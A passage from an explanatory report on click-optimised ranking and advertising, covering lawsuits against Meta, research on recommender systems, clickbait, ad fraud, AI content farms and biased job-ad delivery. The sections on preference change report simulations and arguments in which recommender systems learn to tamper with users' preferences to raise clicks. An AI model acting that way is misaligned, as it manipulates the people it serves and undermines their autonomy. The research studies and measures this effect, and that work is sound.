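Several lawsuits followed, and Meta denies the allegations in all of them. The US Virgin Islands sued in December 2025, and its attorney general called the suit the first effort of its kind by a US attorney general, according to Storyboard18's *U.S. Virgin islands sues Meta over alleged scam profits*. The Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, sued in April 2026, and Santa Clara County in California sued in May. CBS News' *Santa Clara County sues Meta in California* reports that the county's complaint cites the finding that Meta steered scam advertisements towards people who had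 clicked on them before. In October, Rhode Island became the first state to sue, according to Engadget's *Rhode Island sues Meta over its approach to scam ads*. Meta called that lawsuit "unfounded" and said it had removed more than 159 million scam advertisements over the past year, according to Mint's *Why has Rhode Island sued Meta over scam ads*.

### What courts and regulators have found

The largest legal cases so far concern features that keep young people on social media, not clicks on advertisements. Longer visits give a platform more chances to show advertisements, but a finding about endless scrolling doesn't show that a click objective harmed anyone. The table gives the main outcomes of 2026, with dates from PPC Land's *Meta blocks teens from Facebook and Instagram after two hours a day* (2026).

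| Date | Place | Type of outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 March | New Mexico | Jury verdict | Meta broke consumer protection law and must pay $375 million |
| 25 March | Los Angeles | Jury verdict | Meta and YouTube were negligent and must pay $6 million in total |
| 10 July | European Union | Preliminary findings | Instagram and Facebook broke EU law through addictive design |
| 6 August | New Mexico | Judge's ruling | Meta created a public nuisance and must pay $567 million |
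| 26 August | 47 US states and four other jurisdictions | Settlement without admission of liability | Meta will pay up to about $17.2 billion and limit teenagers' use |

A Los Angeles jury decided that Instagram and YouTube had negligently designed addictive features that harmed a Californian woman's mental health, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Meta ordered by New Mexico judge to pay $567 million* (2026). This verdict comes closest to a finding that engagement features injured a particular person.

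New Mexico's case was broader, because it also dealt with the sexual exploitation of children. In March, the jury found that Meta had misrepresented how safe its platforms were for young users. In the second part of the case, Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that the platforms were a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that harms the public at large. He reasoned that their purpose and effect was to "optimize engagement, including in ways that are detrimental to teenagers' health and safety". He ordered monthly limits on teenagers' use and restrictions on notifications, as Reuters' *Meta ordered to pay $567M in New Mexico* reports. Meta said it disagreed with the ruling and would appeal.

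However, the judge did not order Meta to change its ranking algorithm, infinite scroll or video autoplay. Source NM's *New Mexico attorney general lauds ‘historic’ victory over Meta despite antiquated laws* (2026) reports that he cited the First Amendment's protection of free speech and Section 230, a federal law that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. But in April the highest court in Massachusetts held that Section 230 does not block a state's claims about harmful design, and the day before the New Mexico ruling a federal judge decided that algorithmic feeds for minors are not protected speech, according to PPC Land.

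The August settlement ended a trial that had begun eight days earlier. The states had accused Meta of designing Instagram and Facebook to encourage compulsive use by children, misleading the public about the risks, and illegally collecting data on children under 13. Meta denied the allegations, and because it settled, the court did not decide whether they were true.

Reports of the settlement's value differ. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) gives a total of up to $17 billion over ten years, while Meta announced about $18 billion. PPC Land added up the payments in the agreement and found a guaranteed total of $12.19 billion and a maximum of $17.21 billion. Both totals include $459 million for separate complaints about the sharing of users' data. Meta will owe the difference only if Snap, TikTok and YouTube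 accept similar restrictions and the most profitable of them also make comparable payments.

Under the agreement, users under 18 will by default have two hours a day on Instagram and Facebook combined, and no access between midnight and 6 a.m. Only a parent can relax these limits. Meta must hide the number of likes from teenagers by default and offer them the option of a chronological feed of posts from people they follow. If the three competitors join, the daily limit will fall to one hour per app, with a maximum of two hours across Meta's apps. NPR's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026) quotes Meta's chief legal officer as saying that success depends on the other platforms following its lead. If only one company limits engagement, it risks losing its young users to competitors.

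The time limit restricts how much engagement the system can get from each teenager, but it does not change the system's objective. Teenagers who keep the personalised feed will still see posts that Meta's software selects for them. The limit also excludes messaging and videos of at least 22 minutes. PPC Land points out that the video exemption gives Meta a reason to move teenagers towards longer videos, although the company may not recommend them when a user's time runs out.

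Two campaign groups wanted more from the settlement. The Center for Digital Democracy's *Meta Settlement Reaches the Features, Not the Engine* (2026) argues that when design holds young people's attention, the advertising business is working as intended, so removing individual features leaves the cause in place. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) called the new commitments an improvement but said that most of them match existing obligations.

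The European Commission, which enforces the EU's Digital Services Act, has looked more directly at ranking. In July it issued preliminary findings that personalised recommendations, infinite scroll, autoplay and push notifications were sources of addictive design. In April it had also preliminarily found that Meta was failing to keep children under 13 off Instagram and Facebook. Meta can respond before the Commission makes a final decision, which could include a fine of up to 6% of the company's worldwide annual turnover.

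## Do these systems change what people want?

Ranking systems learn from what people click on, but what people see can also change what they click on later. In *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019), a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues that systems built to maximise clicks exploit this effect rather than just finding items their users already like. "The solution is to change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable," he writes, since a predictable user is easier to supply with things to click on. He thinks that people with extreme political views are more predictable, so the system may push its users towards extremes. He counts the revival of fascism among the results.

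This argument combines three claims: that a system would get more clicks if it changed its users in certain ways, that the systems companies run have learned to do this, and that people's views have become more extreme as a result. A system could have an incentive to change its users and never learn to act on it. It could also change their views by accident, without any incentive.

The platform benefits from users with one strong interest, not from predictability itself, since a user who never clicks on anything is perfectly predictable and earns it nothing. If someone clicks on 40% of centrist articles and 20% of left-wing and right-wing ones, the system can get a CTR of 40% at best. If the same person came to click on 70% of right-wing articles and nothing else, it could get 70%. But a devoted gardener is worth as much to the platform as a devoted partisan, so the incentive is to narrow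 people's interests, which need not make them politically extreme. Russell allows that some articles might appeal reliably to die-hard centrists, though he finds it hard to imagine what they would be.

### Short and long horizons

The click models described earlier learn from one impression at a time. If an article makes readers more interested in similar articles, the extra clicks come in later impressions, and training doesn't credit them to the choice to show the first article. With reinforcement learning, a company can instead reward a system for all the clicks it gets from a person over a week or a year. This period is the system's horizon.

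Suppose a reader visits a news site twice, and each time the site can show either a calm article or an angry one. The reader has a 30% chance of clicking on a calm article, which has no lasting effect. The reader has only a 20% chance of clicking on the first angry article, but seeing it raises the chance of clicking on the next angry one to 50%.

A system that maximises the next click shows the calm article on both visits and averages 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6 clicks. A system that maximises total clicks over both visits shows the angry article both times and averages 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7. It gives up 0.1 clicks on the first visit to gain 0.2 on the second. Designers often make later rewards count for less by multiplying them by a discount factor, γ. The angry article is then the better choice if 0.2 + 0.5γ > 0.3 + 0.3γ, which simplifies to γ > 0.5.

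Over a longer horizon, a smaller change in what a reader wants is enough to increase total clicks. If the angry article raised the later click rate only to 35%, showing it would produce fewer expected clicks over two visits (0.55 against 0.6) but more over ten (3.35 against 3).

The change need not be bad for the reader. The first episode of a good documentary series might get fewer clicks than a celebrity clip but bring people back for the other episodes, so a system that counts later clicks would favour it. Optimising over a long horizon can also protect users. When Google's engineers measured how advertisements affect people's later willingness to click, the company ended up showing fewer advertisements on phones.

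A system with a short horizon can also change what people want. If it sometimes picks articles at random to explore, it will eventually show an angry one. The reader then starts clicking on half of all angry articles, the model learns the new rate, and the system keeps showing them. The reader has changed as much as under the long-horizon system, although training didn't reward the change.

### How choosing between models brings the incentive back

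Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, distinguish three stages of an incentive. It is present if some behaviour would improve a system's score, revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system behaves that way. For a model that predicts the next click, the incentive to change users is present but normally not revealed.

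To find out what might reveal it, they built a simple test in which an agent repeatedly chooses to defect or cooperate. The agent's reward depends on its current choice and the one before.

| Previous choice | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −½ | −1 |
| Cooperated | ½ | 0 |

Defecting always gains half a point immediately and loses one point at the next step. Cooperating is like showing the angry article, since it gives up some reward now for more later. An agent that counts only its immediate reward should therefore defect every time, even though constant defection earns −½ per step and constant cooperation earns 0.

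Agents trained in the ordinary way on immediate reward almost always defected, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then trained groups of agents side by side and regularly replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, a method called population-based training. In large groups, agents often cooperated. Each agent still learned only from its immediate reward, but those that happened to have been cooperating had higher scores when the program compared them, so it copied those.

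An A/B test can work in the same way. Suppose the news site compares two next-click models over ten visits per reader. One shows the calm article every time and gets 3 clicks. The other has an error that makes it overrate the angry article, so it shows that article from the start and gets 0.2 + 9 × 0.5 = 4.7 clicks. The site will adopt the faulty model. It will have selected that model because it changed the readers, even though nobody set out to change them. In a note to his book, Russell similarly concedes that simple supervised learning may not alter people's preferences unless a company combines it with A/B testing.

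The same note says that bandit algorithms will have this effect if they keep a record of each user's history. This is less obvious, because the bandit algorithms Yahoo tested were rewarded only for the next click, but Krueger and colleagues found a way it could happen. They tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, with future rewards switched off and no selection between agents. In three of five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. An agent that mostly repeats its last choice collects data in which cooperation usually earns 0 and defection usually earns −½, so its estimates attribute the benefits of earlier choices to the current one. A model trained on click logs could make the same error if angry articles get high click rates mainly from readers changed by earlier angry articles.

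As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues kept moving the agents between copies of the environment so that no agent could benefit from changes it had made itself. This removed most of the cooperation in the simple test but did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news site.

### What happens in simulations

In that news simulation, readers always become more interested in the topic of the article at the top of the page, and they use the site more if they like that article. The software predicts which type of article each reader will click on. Population-based training made the predictions accurate sooner, but also made readers' interests shift faster and further. After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The extra shift appeared only in software that was more than 60% accurate, which suggests that less accurate systems can't exploit the incentive even when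 selection reveals it.

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) is about a system with a long horizon. Kasirzadeh and Evans call user tampering "learnable" if the system could raise its reward by changing the user's preferences. The system "exploits" tampering if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

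The simulation has five users and three news sources, one left-wing, one centrist and one right-wing. Each user receives 30 recommendations, and the reward is the number of clicks. The key assumption is that seeing articles from the other side makes people keener on their own side. This greatly simplifies a pattern found in some research on social media.

With left-wing users, the trained system spent roughly the first quarter of the session learning what they liked. It then showed them mainly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on, before switching to left-wing ones for the second half. It did the reverse with right-wing users. One user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a right-wing one, so showing a right-wing article instead loses an average of 0.3 clicks, and showing seven loses 2.1. If those seven raised the user's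 chance of clicking on left-wing articles to the simulation's maximum of 75%, the next fifteen left-wing articles would bring in an average of 5.25 extra clicks. The system did not use this strategy on the centrist user, whose preferences it could not change, but it did use it on new users who were not part of its training.

Kasirzadeh and Evans also tried a crude alternative that recommended articles at random for the first ten, then stuck with whichever source had done best. It earned a similar number of clicks. They see this as a further reason for concern, because training repeatedly settled on tampering when a safer policy would have done about as well. Tampering therefore brought little extra reward in this simulation, so a company that ruled it out might not lose much.

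Krueger and colleagues' simulation assumes that people grow to like what they see, while Kasirzadeh and Evans's assumes nearly the opposite, that people react against the other side's articles. A system would have to show people quite different things to exploit each tendency. The simulations are good evidence that ordinary training methods can find and use such a tendency if it exists, but not evidence about how real readers respond.

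### A penalty for changing people

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared systems with short and long horizons and tested a way to limit how much they shift users' preferences. Their simulated users gradually adopt preferences that they expect the system to satisfy. The simulation represents each user's tastes as a direction on a circle, and users with certain tastes choose more consistently, so the system can get more engagement from them. Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose conditions in which a long-horizon system could increase engagement by changing users' tastes.

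The long-horizon system drove most users to a single region of the circle, far from where they had started. The short-horizon system pushed them in the same direction, but much less strongly.

To decide which changes to discourage, Carroll and colleagues needed something to compare them with. They used the preferences that each person started with, and also the preferences that the person would have developed if the system had chosen items at random. They called the latter "natural" shifts. The new objective for training was:

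engagement + ν₁ × (value by starting preferences) + ν₂ × (value by natural preferences)

Here ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty, and the experiments weighted all three terms equally. If a system makes people love something they would otherwise have disliked, the first term goes up and the other two go down. The table gives the average totals per user.

| Measure | Short horizon | Long horizon | Long horizon with penalty |
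|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Value by starting preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Value by natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The longer horizon raised engagement by 31%, but users ended up with content that was worthless by their original standards. The penalty fixed this but cut engagement by about 30%, to slightly below the short-horizon system's level. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but few companies would accept it voluntarily.

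A real platform can't observe preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model to infer them from 7,500 records of simulated users' past choices. A system trained with this model did almost as well on the combined measure as one trained on the simulated users themselves (15.5 against 16.1). Real people would be harder to model, partly because their preferences depend on their beliefs about the world as well as on what a site offers them.

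It is also hard to say which changes a system ought to avoid. People change their minds because of good arguments, and a penalty on all change would discourage a system from showing them any. Kasirzadeh and Evans give the example of someone who becomes interested in politics on their own. A system tied to an old model of that person's tastes would serve them badly. Krueger and colleagues would rather remove the incentive to change people than create an incentive to keep them the same. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) worries more generally that a machine meant to satisfy human preferences could gradually mould them into ones that are easier to satisfy, and he points out that culture and propaganda already do this. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That’s a Problem* (2020) reports that one of his suggestions is for machines to learn people's "meta-preferences",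 their views on which ways of changing preferences are acceptable.

### What companies are known to use

YouTube and Meta have both published work on reinforcement learning for recommendations. Carroll and colleagues report that such research has led to significant gains on real platforms, and they describe training for long-term engagement as a growing trend. But De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, call the reinforcement learning methods largely experimental and not yet widely deployed. Both descriptions could be right if a few very large companies use the methods and most others do not. Those few companies would still reach a large share of the world's internet users.

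An outsider can't tell how far ahead a system optimises just from knowing that it uses reinforcement learning. Kuaishou's advertising system, for example, can increase its reward, expected revenue, without changing what users later prefer. To judge whether a system has an incentive to change what people want, an outsider would need to know what the reward is, over what period the company adds it up, and how the company chooses between versions of the system.

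Learning to change people's interests is probably also much harder for these systems than learning to find things people already like. A small change in CTR takes a very large A/B test to detect, even when the change is immediate. A lasting change in someone's interests would show up over weeks, mixed with the effects of everything else the person saw and did. De Pasquale and colleagues cite sparse data and delayed feedback as reasons long-term outcomes are difficult to optimise. A large platform could still find an effect that is similar across millions of users, as Google did with ads blindness. Today's systems seem less likely to have learned how to change each person individually.

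YouTube is the best-known example of a system that seems to lead people towards extremes. Quanta Magazine recounts how a researcher watched footage of Donald Trump's rallies and then received recommendations for white supremacist videos. Videos about jogging led to videos about ultramarathons. But a system that only predicts the next view could produce the same pattern. If many people who watch jogging videos later watch ultramarathon videos, it will learn to recommend ultramarathon videos after jogging videos. The recommendations might still influence people, but the pattern doesn't show that training rewarded the system for influencing them.

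### Experiments on real feeds

During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users from the usual ranked feed to a chronological one (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). These users spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarisation did not detectably change. The wider research project with Meta also found no change in attitudes when people saw fewer reshared posts or less content from like-minded sources, according to Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*.

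This is evidence against ranking having a strong effect that wears off soon after the ranking stops. It is weaker evidence about lasting effects, since the participants had already used ranked feeds before the experiment. If ranking had changed their views years earlier, a few weeks or months without it might not change them back.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that tested this possibility by also switching the algorithm on. The researchers recruited active American users in the summer of 2023, without X's involvement. At the time, X let people choose between a ranked feed and a chronological feed of accounts they followed. The researchers randomly assigned people to one or the other for about seven weeks. The final survey was completed by 4,965 people, of whom 1,206 had previously used the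 chronological feed and 3,759 the ranked one. The table shows the effect of each switch, in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues that matter to Republicans | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers investigations into Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
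| Follows conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All the effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. The algorithm promoted conservative posts and showed fewer posts from traditional media. It also led people to follow conservative activists, whom they kept following after it was switched off. This helps to explain why switching it off did so little. The Facebook and Instagram result may therefore be better evidence of how long the effects of ranking last than of whether ranking has any effects.

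The X experiment is good evidence that a ranked feed can change some political opinions, but it only partly supports Russell. The average shift was in one direction, whereas a system optimising only for predictable users should push left-wing people to the left as well. The researchers found no significant effect on party identification or affective polarisation (how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other). They did not measure whether people's clicks became easier to predict. The effect sizes are also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.8 to 10.2 points for the question about Trump. People who had chosen a chronological feed on X in 2023 may also respond differently from users of other platforms.

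In another experiment on X, Piccardi and colleagues (2025) used a browser extension to move posts that expressed hostility to the other party or anti-democratic attitudes up or down the ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues report that this did change affective polarisation, so the order of posts can influence how people feel about their political opponents. Engagement ranking on Twitter had earlier favoured angry political posts, but Piccardi and colleagues chose which posts to move, so their experiment can't show what a system would learn to do to get clicks. Gauthier and colleagues also note that earlier studies of YouTube found little evidence of filter bubbles, in which people mostly see views they already hold. Those studies are about what the system recommends, and varied recommendations could still change people.

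All these experiments changed what people saw, but not how far ahead the system choosing it was trained to look. To test Russell's claim directly, a platform would have to randomly assign users to two ranking systems, one trained on the next click and the other on clicks over several months. It could then show everyone the same feed and compare how narrow their interests had become and how extreme their views were. Google used the same kind of design to measure ads blindness, so the method is practical, but only the platforms can train the two systems and run the test.

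## What does it do to publishers, advertisers and markets?

When a platform ranks items by clicks, everyone who wants to appear on it has a reason to seek clicks. Publishers rewrite headlines, fraudsters write programs that click, and the platform trains its ranking system on the resulting clicks. The system's predictions also affect who sees each advertisement, what the advertiser pays, and how easily another platform can compete.

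### Headlines that win clicks

Upworthy, a news site that started in 2012, grew very quickly by testing its headlines. Its editors often had to propose 25 headlines for each story. The site then showed the most promising ones to random groups of visitors and compared their click-through rates. *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) analysed 12,448 of these experiments, with 53,699 headlines and 205 million impressions.

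They used a dictionary to count the positive and negative words in each headline. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each negative word raised the CTR by 2.3% and each positive word lowered it by 1.0%. For a story about a spoof government agency, a headline with the words "fake" and "ridiculous" had a CTR of 0.65%, while one with "favorite" and "laughed" had 0.41%. All the headlines in an experiment led to the same story, so the differences came from the wording.

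At the average CTR of 1.39%, one more negative word would bring only about 32 extra clicks per 100,000 impressions. By the rule of thumb for A/B tests, an editor would need about 2.1 million impressions per headline to detect this, and Upworthy's headlines had about 3,800 each, so no editor could have seen the effect in one test. But an editor who always picks the winner will pick negative headlines slightly more often than positive ones, and over thousands of stories this could make a site gloomier without anyone intending it.

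The experiments randomised which headline each reader saw, but not which words each headline contained, so negative headlines may also have differed in other ways, such as being more specific. The dictionary also misclassified some words, such as counting "kind" as positive in a headline that called something "kind of important". Robertson and colleagues repeated the analysis with two other dictionaries and report that the result was robust.

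They also found that Upworthy's later stories had lower CTRs than its early ones, and suggested that the style worked best while it was new. Facebook changed its ranking policies in response to Upworthy's methods. A publisher that depends on clicks therefore has to keep finding new styles. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* describes a reward for negative news besides clicks. Its introduction points out that such sharing would encourage journalists to produce more negative stories.

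### When creators choose clickbait and when they choose quality

Better articles also get more clicks, so ranking by clicks rewards quality as well as clickbait. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, built a mathematical model of how creators divide their effort between the two. In a simple version, each creator chooses an amount of quality, x, and an amount of clickbait, y:

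engagement = x + y

cost to the creator = x + cy

benefit to the user = 1 + x − y

Here c is the cost of a unit of clickbait, which is less than the cost of a unit of quality. The platform shows each user the most engaging item that the user will accept, and users reject any item with a negative benefit to them. A creator earns 1 when the platform shows its item.

Creators start with clickbait because it increases engagement with less effort than quality does. But an item with one unit of clickbait and no quality has zero benefit to users, and they would reject it if it had any more clickbait. To add another half unit of clickbait, the creator has to add half a unit of quality. The most engaging items therefore have a lot of both.

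Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in survey data on tweets, using the author's anger as a measure of clickbait and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation was positive but weak, at 0.13 in Twitter's ranked feeds and 0.09 in chronological ones. Likes are a doubtful measure of quality, since anger may attract them regardless of quality.

The table gives the averages for the item that users see when two creators compete in the simple version of the model.

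| Platform ranks by | Cost of clickbait (c) | Quality | Benefit to user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Engagement | 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.003 |
| Engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Quality | Any | 0.67 | 1.67 |
| Nothing (random choice) | Any | 0 | 1 |

Quality falls when clickbait becomes more expensive. No creator will spend more than the 1 it can earn. If clickbait is free, all the spending goes on quality, but if it costs 0.5 a unit, much of the spending goes on clickbait. Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might improve quality by publishing their ranking formulas, because creators would then waste less effort working out how to exploit them. The last column is a reason for caution, because when clickbait is free, creators add so much of it that users gain nothing from the better content.

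Users in this example would be better off with items chosen at random. Random choice gives creators no reason to invest in quality or to add clickbait, so users keep the basic benefit of 1.

In the model, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality when users differ widely in how much clickbait they tolerate. Each creator then aims at one group, has fewer users to win, and invests less in quality. If all users are alike, ranking by engagement produces at least as much engagement as ranking by quality. The result about random choice also depends on the users. With two groups, ranking by engagement sometimes serves them better than random choice and sometimes worse.

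A platform would struggle to rank by quality because it can't observe quality directly. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that even occasional feedback from users about quality might help. Their model assumes that people can judge an item before they open it. Much clickbait works because people can't do this, so real clickbait may need less quality to attract users than the model implies.

Creators whose work gets early engagement receive more exposure and so more engagement, which makes it hard for newcomers to gain attention. De Pasquale and colleagues point out that this gives creators a reason to use click farms, businesses that sell fake engagement.

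### False clicks

Payment per click makes fraud profitable in two ways. Website owners can use programs to click on the advertisements on their own sites, and advertisers can use up a competitor's budget by clicking on its advertisements. If 8% of the shoe company's 1,200 clicks are fraudulent, it pays for 96 visits that could never lead to a sale.

False clicks also corrupt the training data. Suppose real people click on the shoe advertisement at a rate of 1% on one website and 0.5% on another, but clicks by programs add one percentage point to the second site's rate. The logged CTRs are then 1% and 1.5%, so a system that maximises clicks will move the company's money to the second site, where fewer customers are interested.

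Estimates of fraud vary widely. Lunio judged 8.51% of 2.7 billion paid clicks invalid in the year to August 2025, according to Advanced Television's *$63bn lost to IVT across digital advertising in 2025* (2026). The rate was 5.2% for Google's search advertisements and 24.2% for TikTok. Spider Labs' *Spider AF Report Reveals $25.3B Global First Half Ad Fraud Losses* (2026) gives a rate of 5.58% for four billion clicks in the first half of 2026, up from 4.32% in 2025. Anura's *New Executive Brief Warns CMOs* (2026) puts invalid traffic at 25–28% throughout 2025 and 40% by June 2026. Lunio, Spider Labs and Anura all sell fraud detection, so they benefit from high estimates.

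The Association of National Advertisers (ANA), an American trade body, reports far lower figures. Invalid traffic accounted for 0.2% of spending in the first quarter of 2026, according to ANA's *Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026), and 0.1% in the second, according to Fiducia's *ANA Programmatic Transparency Benchmark* (2026). These are shares of spending, not clicks, and they cover programmatic advertising, in which software buys space across many websites, apps and television services. The data come from advertisers who chose to share detailed records and probably watch their spending more closely than most.

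Nobody can observe a clicker's intentions, so there is no agreed true rate to check these estimates against. Bots are also getting harder to tell from people. Spider Labs classed 20.4% of the bot traffic it caught in January 2025 as advanced, meaning that the programs imitated people's cursor movements, scrolling and irregular timing. By June 2026 the share was 64.4%.

In November 2026, Google began to give advertisers more information about invalid traffic. *Google Ads Rolls Out New Invalid Traffic Overview Card* (Osmundson, 2026) describes a new panel in Google's advertising software that shows estimated savings from invalid traffic, credits issued after billing, and reports for each campaign. The panel helps advertisers see only the invalid traffic that Google detected.

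### Sites that exist to carry advertisements

A website can also profit from worthless impressions when its visitors are real people. *Explaining made-for-advertising* (Rijo, 2026) describes how operators of made-for-advertising sites buy visitors cheaply, usually through clickbait advertisements, and sell advertisers the chance to reach them. Suppose a site pays 2 cents for each visitor, who clicks through a slideshow and sees 40 advertisements. If advertisers pay $1 per thousand impressions, each visitor brings in 4 cents, a profit of 2 cents. The impressions are valid under the usual rules because a person visited the page and the advertisements loaded.

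Language models have made the content of these sites very cheap to produce. DoubleVerify, a company that measures advertising, found a network of more than 200 sites, which it named AutoBait. According to BestMediaInfo's *How AI content farms are quietly looting digital advertising*, an AI-generated slideshow cost the network less than $2.25 and could have 56 slides, with up to eight advertisements on each. At a profit of 2 cents per visitor, such a slideshow would pay for itself after about 113 visitors. The operators instructed the AI to put "fear, anger, shock, and relief" into every paragraph.

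Site operators also use AI to make the advertisements that bring in visitors. Digiday's *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites* (2026) describes advertisements in which AI-generated women offer virtual companionship. People who click on them reach paid search results and low-quality articles. The operators can replace the advertisements within hours, so they may fool the same person again.

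The number of such sites is growing fast. Digiday reports that DeepSee, which tracks them, listed 221,194 domains of "AI slop", or low-quality AI-generated content, up from 96,791 a year earlier. DoubleVerify counted more than five times as many slop sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year before. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports that requests for advertisements on slop pages rose from 184 million in January to 834 million in September. NewsGuard (2026), which rates news sites, had identified only about 3,000 AI content farms by March, but it was looking only for sites that publish news and information.

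Large advertisers spend much less on made-for-advertising sites than they used to. In 2023 ANA found that 21% of its members' impressions were on these sites, according to Adalytics' *Are Amazon and other ad tech vendors serving ANA members’ ads*. ANA (2025) reports that their share of spending was down to 0.39% by the third quarter of 2025. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one measures impressions and the other spending, and impressions on these sites are cheap. The share of spending rose to 1.1% in the first quarter of 2026, the first meaningful increase. Some of that increase may come from newcomers, because the number of advertisers supplying data had grown from 35 to 66 since the previous quarter. The average can also hide large differences, and Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* notes that some advertisers were still putting up to 28.7% of their spending into these sites.

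Companies that sell ad space for publishers have helped keep the share low. Many will not offer a new site's space until the site has existed for some time, and AI slop sites often last only 30 to 60 days, DeepSee's chief executive explains in AdExchanger's *MFA Ad Spend Is Increasing. Is AI Slop To Blame?* (2026). He worries more about operators who buy older, respectable publications that are short of money and turn them into content farms. These sites already have the age and reputation that new sites lack.

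Automated buying may make fraud worse. Spider Labs attributes 71% of the fraud losses on made-for-advertising sites to channels in which software chooses where advertisements appear, such as Google's Performance Max. If the software favours cheap clicks, it may well place advertisements where false clicks are common.

The same approach works on video platforms. DFRLab's *AI-generated YouTube channels co-opt war coverage to farm nearly two billion views* (2026) describes a coordinated network of channels that cover the war in Ukraine with AI-generated presenters and made-up headlines. One video falsely announced that a Russian attack had completely destroyed the port of Mykolaiv.

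### Who sees a job advertisement

An employer may want its advertisement to reach men and women equally, but an auction can prevent this even if nobody intends to discriminate. One cause is that rivals may bid more to reach women. Suppose showing the advertisement is worth 1 cent to the employer, whoever sees it. If rivals bid more than that in 40% of auctions for men and 70% of auctions for women, the employer wins 60% of the auctions for men and 30% of those for women. With equal numbers of auctions, two-thirds of its audience will be men.

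The other cause is click prediction. Suppose the employer bids $1 per click, and the model predicts a CTR of 1.05% for men and 0.95% for women. The advertisement scores 1.05 cents for men and 0.95 cents for women, so against a rival that always scores 1 cent, it wins every auction for men and none for women. Rivals' scores vary in practice, so the effect is usually less extreme, but even with accurate predictions, an auction can turn a small difference in predicted clicks into a large difference in who sees an advertisement.

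In *Algorithmic Bias?*, Lambrecht and Tucker (2019) found the price effect in a field test. They ran an advertisement for careers in science and technology, meant to reach men and women equally, but fewer women saw it. Women aged 25 to 34 are especially valuable to advertisers, as the Lazaridis Institute explains, so it cost more to reach them. Women who did see the advertisement were more likely than men to click. A system that optimised only for clicks would therefore have favoured women, but the higher cost of reaching them outweighed this.

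Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, separated the two causes on Facebook. To test the effect of price, they ran the same advertisement with daily budgets from $1 to $50. The audience was more than 55% male with the lowest budgets and less than 45% male with the highest, which is consistent with low bidders losing the more expensive auctions to reach women.

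Then they kept the budget and target audience the same and changed the content. An advertisement about bodybuilding reached an audience more than 75% male, while the audience for one about cosmetics was more than 90% female. The picture had by far the largest effect. When they swapped the pictures during a campaign, the audiences swapped within about an hour, although men and women were clicking at much the same rates as before.

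This suggested that Facebook's software was analysing the pictures itself and not just learning from people's reactions. To check, Ali and colleagues made pictures about 98% transparent, so that people saw a white square but a computer could still read the image. Among all American users, the invisible pictures with stereotypically male subjects reached an audience close to 60% male, against about 45% for those with stereotypically female ones. People could not have reacted differently to pictures that looked the same, so the difference must have come from the software's predictions.

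The job advertisements had the same target audience, budget and instruction to maximise clicks. In the most extreme cases, the audience reached was 90% male and 72% white for lumber jobs, 85% female for supermarket cashier jobs, and 75% Black for taxi driver jobs. The audiences for housing advertisements ranged from 51% to 72% Black.

Facebook didn't report the race of an audience, so Ali and colleagues inferred it from location. They used North Carolina's voter records to build a target audience in which the white voters lived in one group of regions and the Black voters in another. About 10% of the audience was outside these regions, which makes the figures less precise. They caution that their results describe only the advertisements they ran, not job and housing advertisements in general.

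In 2019 Facebook agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit advertisements by age, gender or ZIP code. But this rule would not have prevented the skew that Ali and colleagues found, because they had not targeted their job advertisements by gender or race. Under a 2022 settlement with the US Justice Department, Meta agreed to build a system that would bring the audience for housing advertisements closer to the mix of people eligible to see them. This addresses delivery directly, but Meta sometimes has to pass over the person it predicts is most likely to click.

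### Does click data protect large platforms?

A platform that records more clicks can predict future clicks more accurately and earn more from each impression. It can use the extra money to attract more users and publishers, who bring in more clicks. A smaller competitor may never catch up, but how far it falls behind depends on how quickly extra data stops being useful.

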